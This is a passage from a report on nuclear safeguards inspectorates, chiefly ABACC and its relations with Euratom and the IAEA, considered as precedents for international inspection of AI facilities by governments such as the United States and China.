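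It is also uncertain how well the measures would work if Euratom itself tried to deceive the IAEA, because no such case has come to light. An operator and several officials from different countries would have to cooperate, probably for years. Inspectors from the United States and China would have far less reason to cover for each other at an AI site than inspectors from Euratom's members, which are close partners. Outsiders might therefore trust their joint findings more readily, but this is an inference, and it would not hold if both governments wanted to hide the same thing from everyone else.

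The partnership's legal basis is also less clear than its working practice. The facility attachments are legal documents, but the papers that set out the partnership's methods are only working papers approved by the Liaison Committee. Mildenstein knows of no conflict between the two but thinks the attachments should prevail if one arose. She also thinks it legally doubtful that the IAEA could extend "one job, one person" to inspecting without Euratom's involvement. The 1973 agreement rests on cooperation, and an inspection by the IAEA alone would exclude Euratom, just as delegating inspections to Euratom would exclude the IAEA.

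Surprise inspections give operators less time to hide anything, but they are hard to coordinate because Euratom needs warning too. Euratom must take part in one type of random inspection that the IAEA announces only 24 to 48 hours ahead, so it keeps inspectors on standby. The IAEA has also made some unannounced inspections alone, without telling the Commission beforehand.

### Looking for undeclared activity

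INFCIRC/193 mainly covers material that operators have declared. It allows the IAEA to request special inspections elsewhere, but strong resistance from governments has made these rare. The Additional Protocol, in force since 30 April 2004 for the EU's members without nuclear weapons, gives the agency a more practical way to look for undeclared activity.

The Additional Protocol divides the duty to inform the IAEA between Euratom and national governments, since much of what it covers lies outside Euratom's powers:

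| Who reports | What they report |
|---|---|
| National governments | Fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, ten-year nuclear plans, and trade in specialised equipment |
| Euratom | Uranium mines, stocks of unprocessed material, and material exempt from safeguards |
| Both | Maps and descriptions of nuclear sites, and some radioactive waste |

IAEA inspectors can use "complementary access" to visit any place on a nuclear site, sometimes with less than two hours' notice. They may also test for traces of nuclear material at any location the agency names. Euratom has little part in these searches. Some governments have asked the Commission to handle part of their reporting, and Mildenstein describes its role under this protocol as that of an information broker. The Euratom treaty could be read as already letting Euratom's inspectors look for undeclared material, but she finds the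 opposite reading equally plausible.

One case shows how the two sets of powers can work together. During complementary access in an EU country, IAEA inspectors found nuclear material that was missing from the accounts. The operator had reported it as used up, discarded or transferred to waste, but it was still on the site, in poor storage. The IAEA took no enforcement measures, but the Commission issued the operator a formal warning in June 2021. This decision is missing from Mildenstein's list of Euratom sanctions, which ends in 2006. She does not regard the case as diversion, but the IAEA's wider access had exposed a false entry in Euratom's accounts.

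The Additional Protocol also lets the IAEA do less routine inspection. Once the agency has concluded that a country has neither diverted nuclear material nor hidden any nuclear activity, it can apply "integrated safeguards", which replace some regular visits with fewer, less predictable ones. The IAEA's *Agreement Reached on Integrated Safeguards in European Union* (2010) announced these arrangements for every EU country without nuclear weapons that had significant nuclear activities.

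The IAEA now plans its inspections around each country as a whole, taking account of that country's circumstances. This is awkward for Euratom, because its members have handed safeguards to the Commission, while the IAEA wants to assess each country separately. Mildenstein thinks this approach can coexist with the New Partnership, which deals with individual plants, but expects the two bodies will have to revise some of their partnership arrangements.

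### Britain loses the regional layer

Britain and France, as nuclear-weapon states, had different terms from the start. The IAEA inspects only some of the French civil installations that Euratom covers. Britain had a similar arrangement under an agreement with Euratom and the IAEA that took effect in 1978.

When Britain decided to leave Euratom along with the EU, it had to replace a system that had covered its civil plants since 1973. *BREXATOM* (Sudakovova, 2019) describes the preparations. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, the national regulator, had to recruit and train safeguards inspectors. The government needed a new computer system to track nuclear material, which was to run alongside Euratom's before taking over in March 2019. Britain also needed a new agreement with the IAEA, because Euratom was a party to the 1978 one, and new nuclear cooperation agreements with supplier countries.

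The government had given formal notice of withdrawal only in March 2017, so this timetable allowed two years. A transition period then kept Euratom safeguards in place until the end of 2020. The draft withdrawal agreement of November 2018 required Britain's new system to match Euratom's in effectiveness and coverage. It also transferred ownership of Euratom's safeguards equipment in Britain to the British, in return for payment. An inspectorate that installed its own monitoring equipment in data centres would need a similar rule on ownership, ideally before any member decided to leave.

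Silke Goldberg, a lawyer cited by Sudakovova, regarded the withdrawal as a political choice rather than a legal necessity. She thought it reflected the government's reluctance to accept the authority of an institution outside Britain. That authority had set Euratom apart from a national inspectorate. At civil plants that the IAEA does not choose to inspect, only British officials now check British operators. This is closer to self-inspection than anything Cole objected to in 1958.

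## Why did Argentina and Brazil open their nuclear plants to each other?

In 1974 West German diplomats proposed SUDATOM, a South American inspectorate modelled on Euratom and very like the "Latinatom" that Sterling Cole had feared. West Germany hoped to sell Brazil eight reactors and uranium enrichment technology, and the inspectorate was meant to calm objections abroad. Brazil was not convinced, according to *“A verification cotton” between crystals* (2025), a study of such proposals from 1967 to 1992 that draws on archives in Argentina, Brazil and Germany.

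Argentina and Brazil set up their own nuclear inspectorate in 1991, although they had looked like poor partners. The military governed Brazil from 1964 and Argentina from 1976, and each country's armed forces had plans for a war with the other. Neither country had joined the NPT, which both considered unfair. Both also claimed a right to "peaceful" nuclear explosions, which some engineers then wanted to use to dig canals and harbours.

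### A dam before a nuclear agreement

The worst quarrel between Argentina and Brazil in the 1970s was over the Itaipu dam, which Brazil and Paraguay were building on the Paraná River a few kilometres upstream of Argentina. Argentina feared that too little water would reach a dam it was planning. When Brazil's foreign minister recommended nuclear cooperation with Argentina in 1974, President Ernesto Geisel wrote on the memorandum that it would have to wait until the two countries had resolved "pending issues", including Itaipu.

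*The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation* (Mallea, Spektor and Wheeler, 2015) counts four failed attempts between 1967 and 1979 to draft a nuclear agreement, three of them by Brazil. It draws on declassified documents and a three-day discussion among former officials from both countries.

An American proposal also failed. In 1977 Paul Findley, a Republican congressman, visited both capitals to suggest that the two countries renounce nuclear explosives and inspect each other without joining the NPT. Argentina liked the idea, partly because it might ease a dispute over safeguards with Canada, one of its main nuclear partners, but Brazil dismissed it as the initiative of a private citizen.

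American pressure led Argentina and Brazil to do their most sensitive nuclear work in secret. A 1978 US law blocked nuclear exports to countries that had not put all their nuclear activities under safeguards, and President Jimmy Carter's administration suspended uranium supplies for a reactor that Argentina was building in Peru. Argentina developed enrichment secretly at Pilcaniyeu, in Patagonia. Brazil's army, navy and air force each set up laboratories for a "parallel programme" that was closed to IAEA inspectors. Brazil funded the programme mainly by trading uranium concentrate for Iraqi oil.

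The two military governments settled the river dispute, together with Paraguay, in October 1979. Argentina accepted Brazil's plans for Itaipu, and Brazil accepted Argentina as a signatory to the treaty. In May 1980 General João Figueiredo, who had spent part of his childhood in Argentina, became the first Brazilian president to visit the country since 1935. He and General Jorge Videla concluded a nuclear cooperation agreement.

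The agreement covered reactor research, uranium prospecting, fuel manufacture and exchanges of nuclear material (Doyle, 1999, *Nuclear Rapprochement in Argentina and Brazil*). It disclosed very little, and neither government promised to give up nuclear explosives or let in inspectors. Both were keeping enrichment programmes secret.

### Early warnings and a small counter-offer

The Falklands War of 1982, in which Britain defeated Argentina, led military planners in Argentina and Brazil to shift their attention to threats from outside the continent. Brazil was officially neutral, but it took over Argentina's consular work in Britain and made it harder for British warships to refuel on the Brazilian coast. Spektor (2015) points out in *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina* that by 1984 Argentina's military academies had stopped teaching that Brazil was the most likely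 enemy.

In November 1983, just before handing power to civilians, Argentina's military government announced that it could enrich uranium at its Pilcaniyeu plant. It had told Brazil's President Figueiredo beforehand in a personal letter. Argentina gave up little by doing so, because the news was about to become public anyway, but no other Latin American president received this courtesy. A Brazilian diplomat then looked into the plant's electricity supply and concluded that it was too small for enrichment on a significant scale. Brazil's nuclear establishment still redoubled its own efforts to enrich uranium.

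Raúl Alfonsín, the elected president who took office in Argentina that December, wanted to go much further. In 1984 a Brazilian diplomat suggested that the two countries jointly renounce nuclear explosions. Argentina agreed, but Brazil's foreign ministry could not win support at home and had to withdraw the idea. In May 1985 Alfonsín's government proposed mutual inspections.

Argentina wanted each side to know that the other was not about to make a nuclear explosive, according to the Wilson Center's *Resolving the Dilemma of Nuclear Mistrust*, which presents documents from both foreign ministries. The government also wanted to protect industrial secrets and develop the two nuclear industries together. Argentina also had foreign critics in mind. Rubens Barbosa, a Brazilian ambassador, observed at the time that a regional system would shield Argentina's unsafeguarded programme from suspicion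 and spare the country from joining the NPT.

Brazil moved more slowly because its new civilian president, José Sarney, was weak. He had taken office only because the president-elect, Tancredo Neves, fell ill and died, and Sarney needed the goodwill of the armed forces. In the months before Sarney and Alfonsín met, the press reported that Brazil's army minister favoured developing a bomb, and the worried Argentine ambassador asked to see the foreign minister. On 10 October 1985 a Brazilian air force plane bound for Chile left its route and flew over Pilcaniyeu twice.

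The presidents met at Foz do Iguaçu, on the border, at the end of November. Alfonsín offered to visit the Itaipu dam with Sarney, which showed that Argentina had dropped its old grievance over the dam and gave away no secrets. He then proposed mutual safeguards again. Sarney agreed only to a working group, which had no right to inspect anything but brought diplomats and nuclear officials together regularly.

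In August 1986 the newspaper *Folha de São Paulo* revealed shafts at Serra do Cachimbo, in the Amazon, and reported that the air force had drilled them for nuclear tests. Brazil told Argentina that the shafts were for nuclear waste. Argentina did not press the matter, although Brazil kept denying until 1990 that it had a test site.

### Presidents inside the enrichment plants

Alfonsín next invited Sarney to the Pilcaniyeu plant, which Argentina knew had worried Brazil, and Sarney went in July 1987. The world had known about the plant for almost four years, so the visit disclosed only its size and condition. Even so, Argentina was showing home-grown technology to a competitor that had not yet announced any of its own.

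Brazil had already let Argentine nuclear officials into one of its laboratories in December 1986, Doyle writes. Its navy had secretly studied enrichment and reprocessing there. In September 1987 Brazil announced that it, too, could enrich uranium. Sarney first sent the diplomat Rubens Ricupero to Buenos Aires with a letter for Alfonsín, just as Argentina had given Brazil advance notice of its own announcement in 1983.

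Ricupero later recalled that Brazil's success made cooperation easier, because it was "as if we had tied the game". Brazil's nuclear establishment had been unwilling to accept a freeze while Argentina was ahead, but once the two countries were level, a freeze would not lock either into second place.

Sarney also invited Alfonsín to the Aramar centre at Iperó, where the Brazilian navy enriched uranium. Rex Nazareth, the head of Brazil's nuclear commission, advised against it because he feared, correctly, that one visit would lead to demands for greater openness. On 8 April 1988 the presidents opened the centre together and turned the working group into a standing committee that would meet every 120 days. In November Sarney visited Ezeiza, near Buenos Aires, where Argentina was developing reprocessing technology.

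None of these visits was an inspection. Technical staff also visited both enrichment plants, but the declarations gave them no right to measure uranium or return without an invitation. Nuclear Engineering International lists the declaration that followed the Pilcaniyeu visit as a statement of intent to end nuclear secrecy. The text, in the IAEA's *Communications Received from Argentina and Brazil* (1988), is more cautious, praising the visit and the exchange of information without obliging either side to disclose anything.

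### From visits to inventories

Carlos Menem became president of Argentina in 1989 and Fernando Collor president of Brazil in 1990. Both came from opposition parties, but they built on the nuclear understandings that some observers had feared they would undo. In September 1990 Collor went to Cachimbo and threw a spadeful of lime into one of the shafts, which made Brazil's earlier denials hard to sustain. He then renounced peaceful nuclear explosions in a speech at the United Nations.

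On 28 November 1990, again at Foz do Iguaçu, Menem and Collor approved a common accounting and control system for all nuclear activities in both countries. An English translation that Burns (1990), in *Declaration on the Common Nuclear Policy of Brazil and Argentina*, sent to members of the US nuclear regulator shows how quickly they meant to begin. They gave their officials 45 days, until 12 January 1991, to:

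- exchange descriptive lists of all their nuclear facilities;
- exchange declarations of their initial stocks of nuclear material;
- carry out the first inspections of each other's central record systems;
- present the accounting system to the IAEA.

The first inspections therefore checked the accounting records rather than the uranium itself. Even so, the exchange opened both countries to more scrutiny than the presidential tours had. A visitor on a tour sees one plant on one day, whereas the other side can check a full list of plants and a record of opening stocks for years. If an unlisted plant were later discovered, the country that owned it would have to explain the omission.

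The two presidents also wanted a separate organisation to run the system. This surprised the specialists drafting it, who had expected each country's nuclear commission to inspect the other's plants. Marco Marzo, a Brazilian safeguards expert who later headed ABACC, recalled that the plan changed because any anomaly found under direct inspection could start a dispute between the two governments, while an independent agency could deal with it first.

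The agency would also act as a buffer between the two countries and the IAEA. *“A verification cotton” between crystals* takes its title from a Brazilian naval officer who compared this buffer to cotton between two hard but fragile crystals. He wanted to make inspection of Brazil's programme possible while easing fears of industrial espionage. Neither government wanted a single regional authority like Euratom, so both kept their national commissions, which would train the new agency's technical staff.

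The two countries signed the agreement creating ABACC in Guadalajara, Mexico, on 18 July 1991, according to the IAEA's *Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina and the Federative Republic of Brazil*. They also gave up all nuclear explosives, because there was no technical way to tell a peaceful device from a military one. This ended the exception for peaceful explosions that they had claimed since the 1960s.

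### Which causes fit the dates?

Two military governments made the 1980 agreement, so democracy can't have started the process, but it is a better explanation for the later steps. Alfonsín's government proposed inspections within a year and a half of taking office. Brazil's first civilian government after military rule, under Sarney, turned them down, and Brazil took another five years to agree. Civilian government was apparently not enough until the civilians could also overrule the armed forces. Sarney depended on the armed forces, which explains much of the delay. Collor, the first Brazilian president in more than two decades to win a direct election, accepted inspections eight months after taking office.

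Economic opening explains the final steps better than the early ones. Menem and Collor had promised to control inflation and wanted foreign investment and technology. Their unsafeguarded nuclear programmes made both harder to get and used up scarce public money. But Argentina proposed inspections in 1985, a year before the two countries agreed to phase out trade barriers.

Some participants in the 1998 workshop that Doyle summarises thought later growth had proved the economic case for openness. Trade between the two countries rose from about $1 billion in 1985 to nearly $15 billion in 1998. But trade barriers were also removed over the same period, so these figures can't show how much nuclear openness contributed.

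Shared resentment of US-led export controls fits the timing of the 1980 agreement, which came two years after the American law. But resentment alone could have kept both countries closed, and it did lead them to do their enrichment work in secret. It led towards inspection because the two governments needed a way to answer foreign suspicion without joining a treaty they disliked. Brazilian officials came to see a common front with Argentina as protection against tighter global rules.

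The controls delayed nuclear projects and raised their costs, but some workshop participants thought that they had also made Argentina and Brazil less likely to accept global rules. Mutual inspection alone did not satisfy the US government. The day after the 1990 declaration, the White House press secretary, Fitzwater (1990), welcomed it but said that he expected it to lead to comprehensive IAEA safeguards.

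ABACC's own staff give much of the credit to engineers. Sonia Fernández Moreno, an ABACC director interviewed for *ABACC to the future* (Dunlap, 2022), said that confidence grew first among nuclear engineers and technicians and then reached political leaders. Early contacts between the two countries support her account. In 1973 and 1974 the director of Argentina's Atucha nuclear power station received Brazilian visitors and urged the two countries to work together. Regular technical exchanges began in 1977.

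But these contacts could not produce an agreement while the river dispute lasted, and Argentina's enrichment announcement still surprised Brazilian officials in 1983. Nuclear specialists did not always favour openness either. Nazareth, for example, objected to the Iperó visit. The engineers probably did more to make inspection workable than to bring it about. By 1990 many experts from both countries had learned the same methods in American safeguards courses, which helped them put the new system into practice quickly.

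### Was there an arms race to stop?

ABACC's value as a precedent depends on how much Argentina and Brazil feared each other. If they were close to a nuclear arms race, mutual inspection worked between rivals with strong reasons to cheat. But if their fears were fairly modest, ABACC shows only that two governments could build on the confidence they already had.

Spektor divides earlier historians into two camps. João Resende-Santos and Charles Kupchan thought each country had developed nuclear technology partly as insurance against the other. On this view, Argentina sought an accommodation because it was growing weaker and could no longer keep up. Doyle, John Redick and others accept that the two countries were suspicious of each other, but argue that neither saw the other as an imminent threat.

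There is evidence of danger. Both countries built enrichment plants outside safeguards, and Brazil sped up its work when Argentina announced success. A Brazilian minister reportedly spoke in favour of a bomb, and the air force drilled what appear to have been test shafts. After the Falklands War, some Argentine officers also discussed how useful nuclear weapons would be, although they were thinking of Britain, not Brazil.

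Yet Doyle found little evidence that either country ever decided to build a weapon. Spektor found no compelling evidence that Brazil had held back its programme for fear of provoking Argentina, and concludes that Argentine progress did not alarm Brazil's leaders enough to require a targeted response. Kassenova (2016) writes in *Brazil, Argentina, and the Politics of Global Nonproliferation and Nuclear Safeguards* that the two countries' competition, unlike that between India and Pakistan, "never grew into an arms race". Dunlap describes a long competition for prestige between "rivals rather than mortal enemies".

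Two institutions involved in the same oral-history project describe its findings differently. The University of Birmingham's *Workshop on The Origins of Argentina Brazil Nuclear Cooperation* (2012) concludes that a political rivalry never became a nuclear one. The Wilson Center's *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation* credits the two governments with "averting a competitive spiral" in nuclear technology and calls their decision to trust each other a leap of faith. Both are partly right, because the countries competed over enrichment, but there is no good evidence that they raced to build bombs.

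The former officials' memories should be treated with some caution. Mallea and colleagues warn that diplomats from both countries tend to make the cooperation sound smoother than it was, since its success helps them resist stricter global inspection. At the 2012 meeting, Argentine participants recalled that the Cachimbo shafts had caused bewilderment but no major concern, but at a 1996 workshop nobody had challenged the claim that the shafts seriously worried officials and scientists on both sides. Documents about Brazil's secret programme are still scarce.

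The timing was also somewhat lucky. The two countries opened up while their secret programmes were still modest, so each could show the other its most sensitive plant without revealing an imminent threat. Pilcaniyeu was too small to worry Brazil, and Mallea and colleagues leave open how Brazil would have reacted to a plant that could enrich uranium on an industrial scale.

On balance the record supports the milder account, so ABACC is weaker evidence that mutual inspection can work between rivals who fear each other more, as the United States and China may over AI. The record also suggests that much of the value of mutual inspection lay in persuading foreign governments, which had once worried that Argentina and Brazil might build a bomb together. ABACC had to show those governments more than mutual trust, because partners in a secret bomb programme would have trusted each other too.

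## How does an ABACC inspection work, and how independent is it?

ABACC has no full-time inspectors and no laboratories of its own. It borrows specialists from Argentina's nuclear industry to check Brazilian plants and from Brazil's to check Argentine plants. The two countries also run the organisation as equal partners.

Four government officials, two from each country, serve as commissioners and set ABACC's policy. In the mid-1990s each country sent the head of its nuclear authority and a diplomat, and the commissioners Dunlap lists for 2022 held similar posts. The Secretariat, which runs the inspections, has six Argentine and six Brazilian officers, according to ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025). Each technical area, such as accounting or inspection planning, has an officer from each country. The top two officials, the Secretary and Deputy Secretary, swap posts every year.

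Marco Marzo, the Brazilian who later headed ABACC, explained its system to an audience in Israel in the mid-1990s, when he was one of its planning officers. *Afternoon Session*, published by ISIS, a Washington institute that studies nuclear proliferation, contains his talk and the questions that followed. He was promoting his own organisation but was frank about its problems.

ABACC then had about 70 inspectors, half from each country. The governments proposed names, the Commission approved a list, and the Secretariat chose people from it for each inspection. By 2024 the list had grown to 100 inspectors, and the Secretariat called on 55 of them that year. Inspectors keep their ordinary jobs in the nuclear industry and work for ABACC only during a mission.

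This keeps ABACC cheap. Dunlap puts its budget at about $5 million a year, split equally between the two countries. The IAEA's regular safeguards budget is around €150 million, according to Marzo (2025), in *Future Challenges of Nuclear Non-Proliferation and Safeguards*. But ABACC's real cost is probably higher than its budget. In the mid-1990s it paid inspectors' travel and a daily allowance, while their own countries kept paying their salaries.

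### From briefing to report

How often ABACC inspects a plant depends mainly on how much nuclear material the plant holds and how quickly someone could turn that material into a weapon. Good measurements, seals and cameras can reduce the number of visits. Marzo thought these criteria gave operators more certainty than the IAEA's, which in his view were so broad that the agency could inspect as often as it liked.

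The Secretariat tries to pair a safeguards specialist with someone who works in the kind of plant being inspected. At a fuel factory, for example, the specialist concentrates on the accounts and measurements, while a fuel engineer compares the plant with its declared design and is more likely to notice an unexplained change. Two ABACC directors told Dunlap that IAEA inspectors may not know a plant's technology in such detail.

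Under the rule of crossed inspection, both members of the team come from the country that is not being inspected, which ABACC says is meant to keep inspections impartial. The inspectors start at ABACC's headquarters in Rio de Janeiro, where the staff brief them on the plant and give them instruments and metal seals. The staff have already marked each seal with a distinctive "fingerprint" and photographed it. When an inspector later removes the seal and brings it back, the staff cut it open and compare the mark with the photograph, which should expose a forged replacement.

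The operator accompanies the inspectors throughout their visit to the plant. The inspectors carry out the usual checks of accounts, stock, seals and cameras, and may take samples for laboratory analysis. ABACC sends Brazilian samples to Argentine laboratories and Argentine samples to Brazilian ones, so neither country analyses samples from its own plants.

Marzo complained that moving samples around South America was difficult and expensive. Uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants process as a gas, is especially hard to transport. ABACC has developed a way to capture it on alumina pellets, which makes the shipment less radioactive and removes the risk of a uranium leak, according to Luers in *Nuclear Verification in the South American Cone*. ABACC first used the method in a routine inspection in 2024, when it was still asking the IAEA to approve the method for the IAEA's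 own routine use.

After the visit, the inspectors write a report, return the equipment and enter their results in a database. Gonzalez, de Araujo and colleagues (2024), in *Three Decades of ABACC*, say that the report must include the inspectors' own judgement of the results and of whether the checks were adequate. It must be thorough because the inspectors soon return to their regular jobs, and others may have to follow up their findings. ABACC's permanent staff then make a second evaluation and send the conclusions to the national safeguards authority.

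Inspectors spend more time on travel, preparation and writing than on the inspection itself. In 1995 they worked 1,489 person-days for ABACC, of which 683 were inside plants. In 2024 they worked 1,222 person-days, of which 543 were inside plants.

A discrepancy that nobody can explain may become an "anomaly", which the Secretariat must report to the Commission. The Commission then informs the government concerned. If the Commission finds that a country has broken the bilateral agreement, it informs both governments, and the country must remedy the breach. The procedure that Gonzalez and colleagues describe includes no fines or court orders.

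### How many inspections?

ABACC carried out 11 inspections in 1992 and 144 in 1995 by its own count at the time. Those totals include checks of a plant's design, which ABACC now counts separately. The table separates them for every year:

| Year | Inspections of material | Design checks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| 1993 | 24 | 11 | 35 |
| 1994 | 113 | 73 | 186 |
| 1995 | 139 | 5 | 144 |
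| 2020 | 114 | 70 | 184 |
| 2024 | 112 | 61 | 173 |

The number of inspections has changed little since ABACC reached full operation in the mid-1990s. ABACC reports that it carried out 119 inspections at 75 facilities in 2025. Its monitoring equipment has changed much more. Marzo called surveillance a weak point in the 1990s, when ABACC was installing its first surveillance system, at a Brazilian enrichment plant. The US Department of Energy provided $400,000 for the equipment. By 2024 ABACC had 47 cameras of its own and applied 1,265 seals in a year.

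Argentina has 50 facilities and Brazil has 25, but in 2024 inspectors spent 387 person-days in Brazil and only 156 in Argentina. Much of the difference came from Brazil's Angra 2 power station, where ABACC kept inspectors almost continuously between April and September while the operator moved spent fuel into dry storage. ABACC can do this in a system of two countries, but a few such jobs at once would strain a force of part-time inspectors.

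Brazil also received 15 of the year's 17 unannounced inspections. ABACC does not explain the imbalance, but Brazil's enrichment plants are a likely reason, because ABACC first developed unannounced inspections for one of them.

### A surprise visit to a naval base

That plant is at Iperó, on a Brazilian navy site about 100 km from São Paulo. Unannounced inspections began there in early 1995. Marzo explained how ABACC kept them secret, even though half of its officers were Brazilian.

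Marzo shared responsibility for planning with an Argentine colleague, whom he called Mr Biaggio. Biaggio would tell him that he intended to inspect the plant within the next four weeks. Marzo heard nothing more until the inspection was over. The team consisted of an Argentine inspector and an Argentine ABACC officer, and neither needed a visa to enter Brazil.

The inspectors took a day to travel to Rio and half a day to prepare. They then took a two-hour flight to São Paulo and drove for about an hour to the plant. At the entrance they showed their passports, and the operator checked their names against a list of authorised inspectors. The operator could delay them for no more than two hours. If an official from Brazil's nuclear authority arrived in time, he joined the inspection, but the team did not have to wait for him.

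According to Marzo, ABACC took about three days to arrange an inspection but gave the operator only two hours' notice. But he knew roughly when to expect one, and the Argentines had to pass through Rio on their way to the plant, so someone determined to learn of an inspection might have watched for them. Marzo also admitted that the navy's hierarchy and secrets, and the other installations on the site, caused many practical difficulties.

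Two hours is probably too short to dismantle a row of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, without leaving signs of the work, but it would be long enough to stop a computer job and delete files. Inspectors of a data centre could not rely on a rule like this unless something at the site had already recorded what the computers were doing. This is an inference from the nuclear case, as Marzo was discussing only uranium.

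The visits to Iperó also show that ABACC's remit covers military laboratories that hold uranium, under the same system as civil ones. Argentina and Brazil promised to use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes, and they did not exempt their armed forces from inspection. Fuel for naval reactors, however, raises separate questions.

### A refusal that reached a president

In Marzo's other case, an operator refused to give ABACC's inspectors some information they had asked for. Marzo did not name the plant or the country. Back in Rio, the inspectors told ABACC's evaluation officers that they could not reach a conclusion about the plant's nuclear material.

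The officers immediately informed the head of the Secretariat, who sent a fax to all four commissioners. The commissioner from the foreign ministry of the country concerned told his minister, who told the president. The president instructed the people responsible to hand over the information. ABACC had it within a week and could complete the inspection.

Marzo contrasted this with the IAEA, where the Board of Governors might not meet for three months and an anomaly could take years to settle. But ABACC obtained the information because a president wanted the system to work. If he had supported the operator, the other government would have had to decide how hard to press for the information. Euratom's inspectors can ask for a court order, though they too depend on the national authorities to enforce it.

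ABACC has also obtained access that the agreement did not guarantee. Argentina had stopped building a large reprocessing plant near Buenos Aires. Because the site held no nuclear material, Argentina did not have to tell ABACC about it. ABACC asked to see the plant anyway, and its inspectors confirmed that work had stopped and found that the plant had been partly dismantled.

A member of the audience asked whether ABACC could investigate a suspicious press report. Marzo answered that he could not point to an article of the agreement giving it this right, but he was sure the two governments would cooperate if ABACC had good reasons, because a refusal would create a serious political problem. He also said he did not know what would happen if relations between Argentina and Brazil went bad. Inspectors would need access most then, and informal access would probably disappear first.

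### Independent, but not twice over

The Quadripartite Agreement, which brought the IAEA into the same plants, took effect in March 1994, more than two years after the parties signed it. Brazil's Congress was slow to approve it, but Marzo thought the delay was fortunate because ABACC needed the time to prepare.

The two countries had designed their common accounting system around an older type of IAEA agreement, which covers particular plants and materials. They now had to rewrite it to match INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's template for inspecting all of a country's nuclear material. Plant operators also had to change their records and reports.

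The IAEA verifies ABACC's findings on much the same terms as it verifies Euratom's. Like Euratom's 1973 agreement, the Quadripartite Agreement requires ABACC and the IAEA each to reach independent conclusions while avoiding unnecessary duplication. Marzo said that these two requirements conflict and that this made daily work difficult.

At first, ABACC and the IAEA duplicated nearly all of each other's work. Five or six inspectors might crowd into a very small laboratory that held a few kilograms of natural uranium, and each inspectorate put its own seal on the same item. IAEA inspectors also brought their own multi-channel analysers from Vienna. These instruments sort radiation by energy, which helps inspectors identify nuclear material. ABACC's inspectors had the same kind of instrument, but to stay independent, the IAEA inspectors would not use it until their own broke down.

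Marzo blamed the IAEA's reluctance to cooperate with ABACC on its difficult history with Euratom. But the agency had by then agreed to share work with Euratom under the New Partnership Approach, so it evidently did not object to sharing in principle. It had also worked with Euratom for nearly two decades, whereas ABACC was new. Marzo suggested that the IAEA could use ABACC's instruments after calibrating them with its own reference material. The IAEA could then detect a false reading without carrying a second instrument from Vienna.

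The two bodies began drafting coordination guidelines in February 1995. Marzo compared the early text to "water with sugar", because it did little more than let them use electronic seals that both could read. They approved the guidelines in 1997.

### Joint inspections today

ABACC and the IAEA now carry out most of their inspections together. ABACC's inspectors coordinate the joint visits, including unannounced ones, and the two bodies share cameras, seals and measuring instruments. ABACC owned 47 of the 80 surveillance cameras in Argentine and Brazilian plants in 2024. Equipment at three Argentine power reactors and one Brazilian reactor sends reports on its own condition to headquarters, so technicians can repair a fault before inspectors lose track of the material.

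ABACC and IAEA inspectors also audit a plant's accounts jointly, using software that ABACC wrote. The IAEA adopted the first version in 2004, according to ABACC's *Messages from the Secretaries*. According to ABACC's *Our Work*, inspectors from both bodies also attend a workshop on procedures at Brazil's enrichment plants. Officials still spend a good deal of time on coordination, and in 2024 ABACC and the IAEA held 28 technical meetings, some with the national authorities.

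This goes well beyond sharing seals, but Marzo still thinks the IAEA duplicates too much of the regional inspectorates' work. In his 2025 paper he calculates that about 37 per cent of the agency's spending on safeguards in 2023 went on countries that Euratom or ABACC already inspects. He writes that the IAEA has never seriously discussed how to use regional inspectorates' findings in its own evaluations. A group of experts convened by the agency's director general proposed ways to do so in 1999, and other studies suggested statistical audits, but Marzo says the IAEA ignored them. The agency also has not published a standard that a regional inspectorate could meet to earn more trust.

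The complaint about the lack of a published standard is fair, because without one ABACC can't know what it would have to improve. The cost argument is weaker. Repeating ABACC's work makes IAEA inspections more expensive, but IAEA inspectors are the only people in these plants who answer to neither Argentina nor Brazil. The IAEA could save money by repeating only a random sample of ABACC's checks, as Fischer proposed for Euratom in 1973. It would lose much more of its independent oversight if it accepted ABACC's conclusions without repeating any checks.

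Shared equipment carries the same risk here as in Europe. An error in ABACC's audit software could mislead both inspectorates, unless the IAEA tests the software or occasionally checks the accounts by another method.

### Could the two countries block a finding, or hide one?

ABACC describes itself as independent of both governments, and some of its arrangements support this. Its officers have legal immunities in both countries. In the mid-1990s they earned about twice as much as people in similar posts at home, which Marzo thought helped them act independently. When asked, he said he had never felt political pressure.

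The Commission is less independent because its members are government officials. They decide whether to declare that a country has broken the agreement. If Argentine inspectors reported uranium missing from a Brazilian plant, but Brazil's two commissioners rejected the evidence, the Commission would be split two against two.

That could delay a formal finding, but Argentina would still know about the problem, because its inspectors would have found it and its commissioners would have seen the Secretariat's report. Argentina could then raise the matter with Brazil directly. Other countries, however, might hear only that ABACC had reached no conclusion.

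A cover-up that both governments wanted would be harder to expose. Each could tell its inspectors to overlook the other's secret work. Having equal numbers of inspectors from each country protects Argentina from Brazil, but it would not protect other countries. ABACC's supporters give three answers to this concern, some stronger than others.

One protection is that ABACC's inspectors come from rival countries. Marzo said the inspectors were proud to represent their country and knew how bad it would be if the other country built a nuclear weapon. This gives an Argentine inspector a strong reason to report Brazilian cheating, but it offers much less protection if his own government is helping Brazil cheat. Even without such collusion, an engineer who writes a harsh report on the other country's plant may wonder how its inspectors will treat his own plant.

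Marzo also thought it very unlikely that some of the two countries' nuclear experts could work on a secret project without the others noticing, because the nuclear community was small. Almost everyone in the two countries who knew how to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel was involved with ABACC as an inspector or adviser. Enrichment experts from both sides met about every six months to review ABACC's methods.

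Regular contact between specialists may not be enough to expose a secret. Argentina's enrichment plant surprised Brazil in 1983, even though specialists from the two countries were already meeting regularly. The contacts became much closer after ABACC was founded, so a secret would be harder to keep now. But people who have worked together for years may also be slow to suspect one another, or reluctant to accuse a friend.

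The IAEA's own checks are the best answer, because the agency does not depend on either government's willingness to accuse the other. After the Quadripartite Agreement took effect, IAEA officials visited plants of every kind and asked about past production to see whether the countries' first declarations of their stocks were complete. They were especially careful because South Africa had revealed, during a similar check, that it had built nuclear weapons and taken them apart. Marzo said the IAEA had found no undeclared activities in Argentina or Brazil, though he suspected the officials had not received an answer to every question.

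On this evidence ABACC is well protected against cheating by one member, but outsiders need the IAEA to guard against cheating by both. An inspectorate for AI run only by the United States and China would have the same weakness.

### Euratom and ABACC compared

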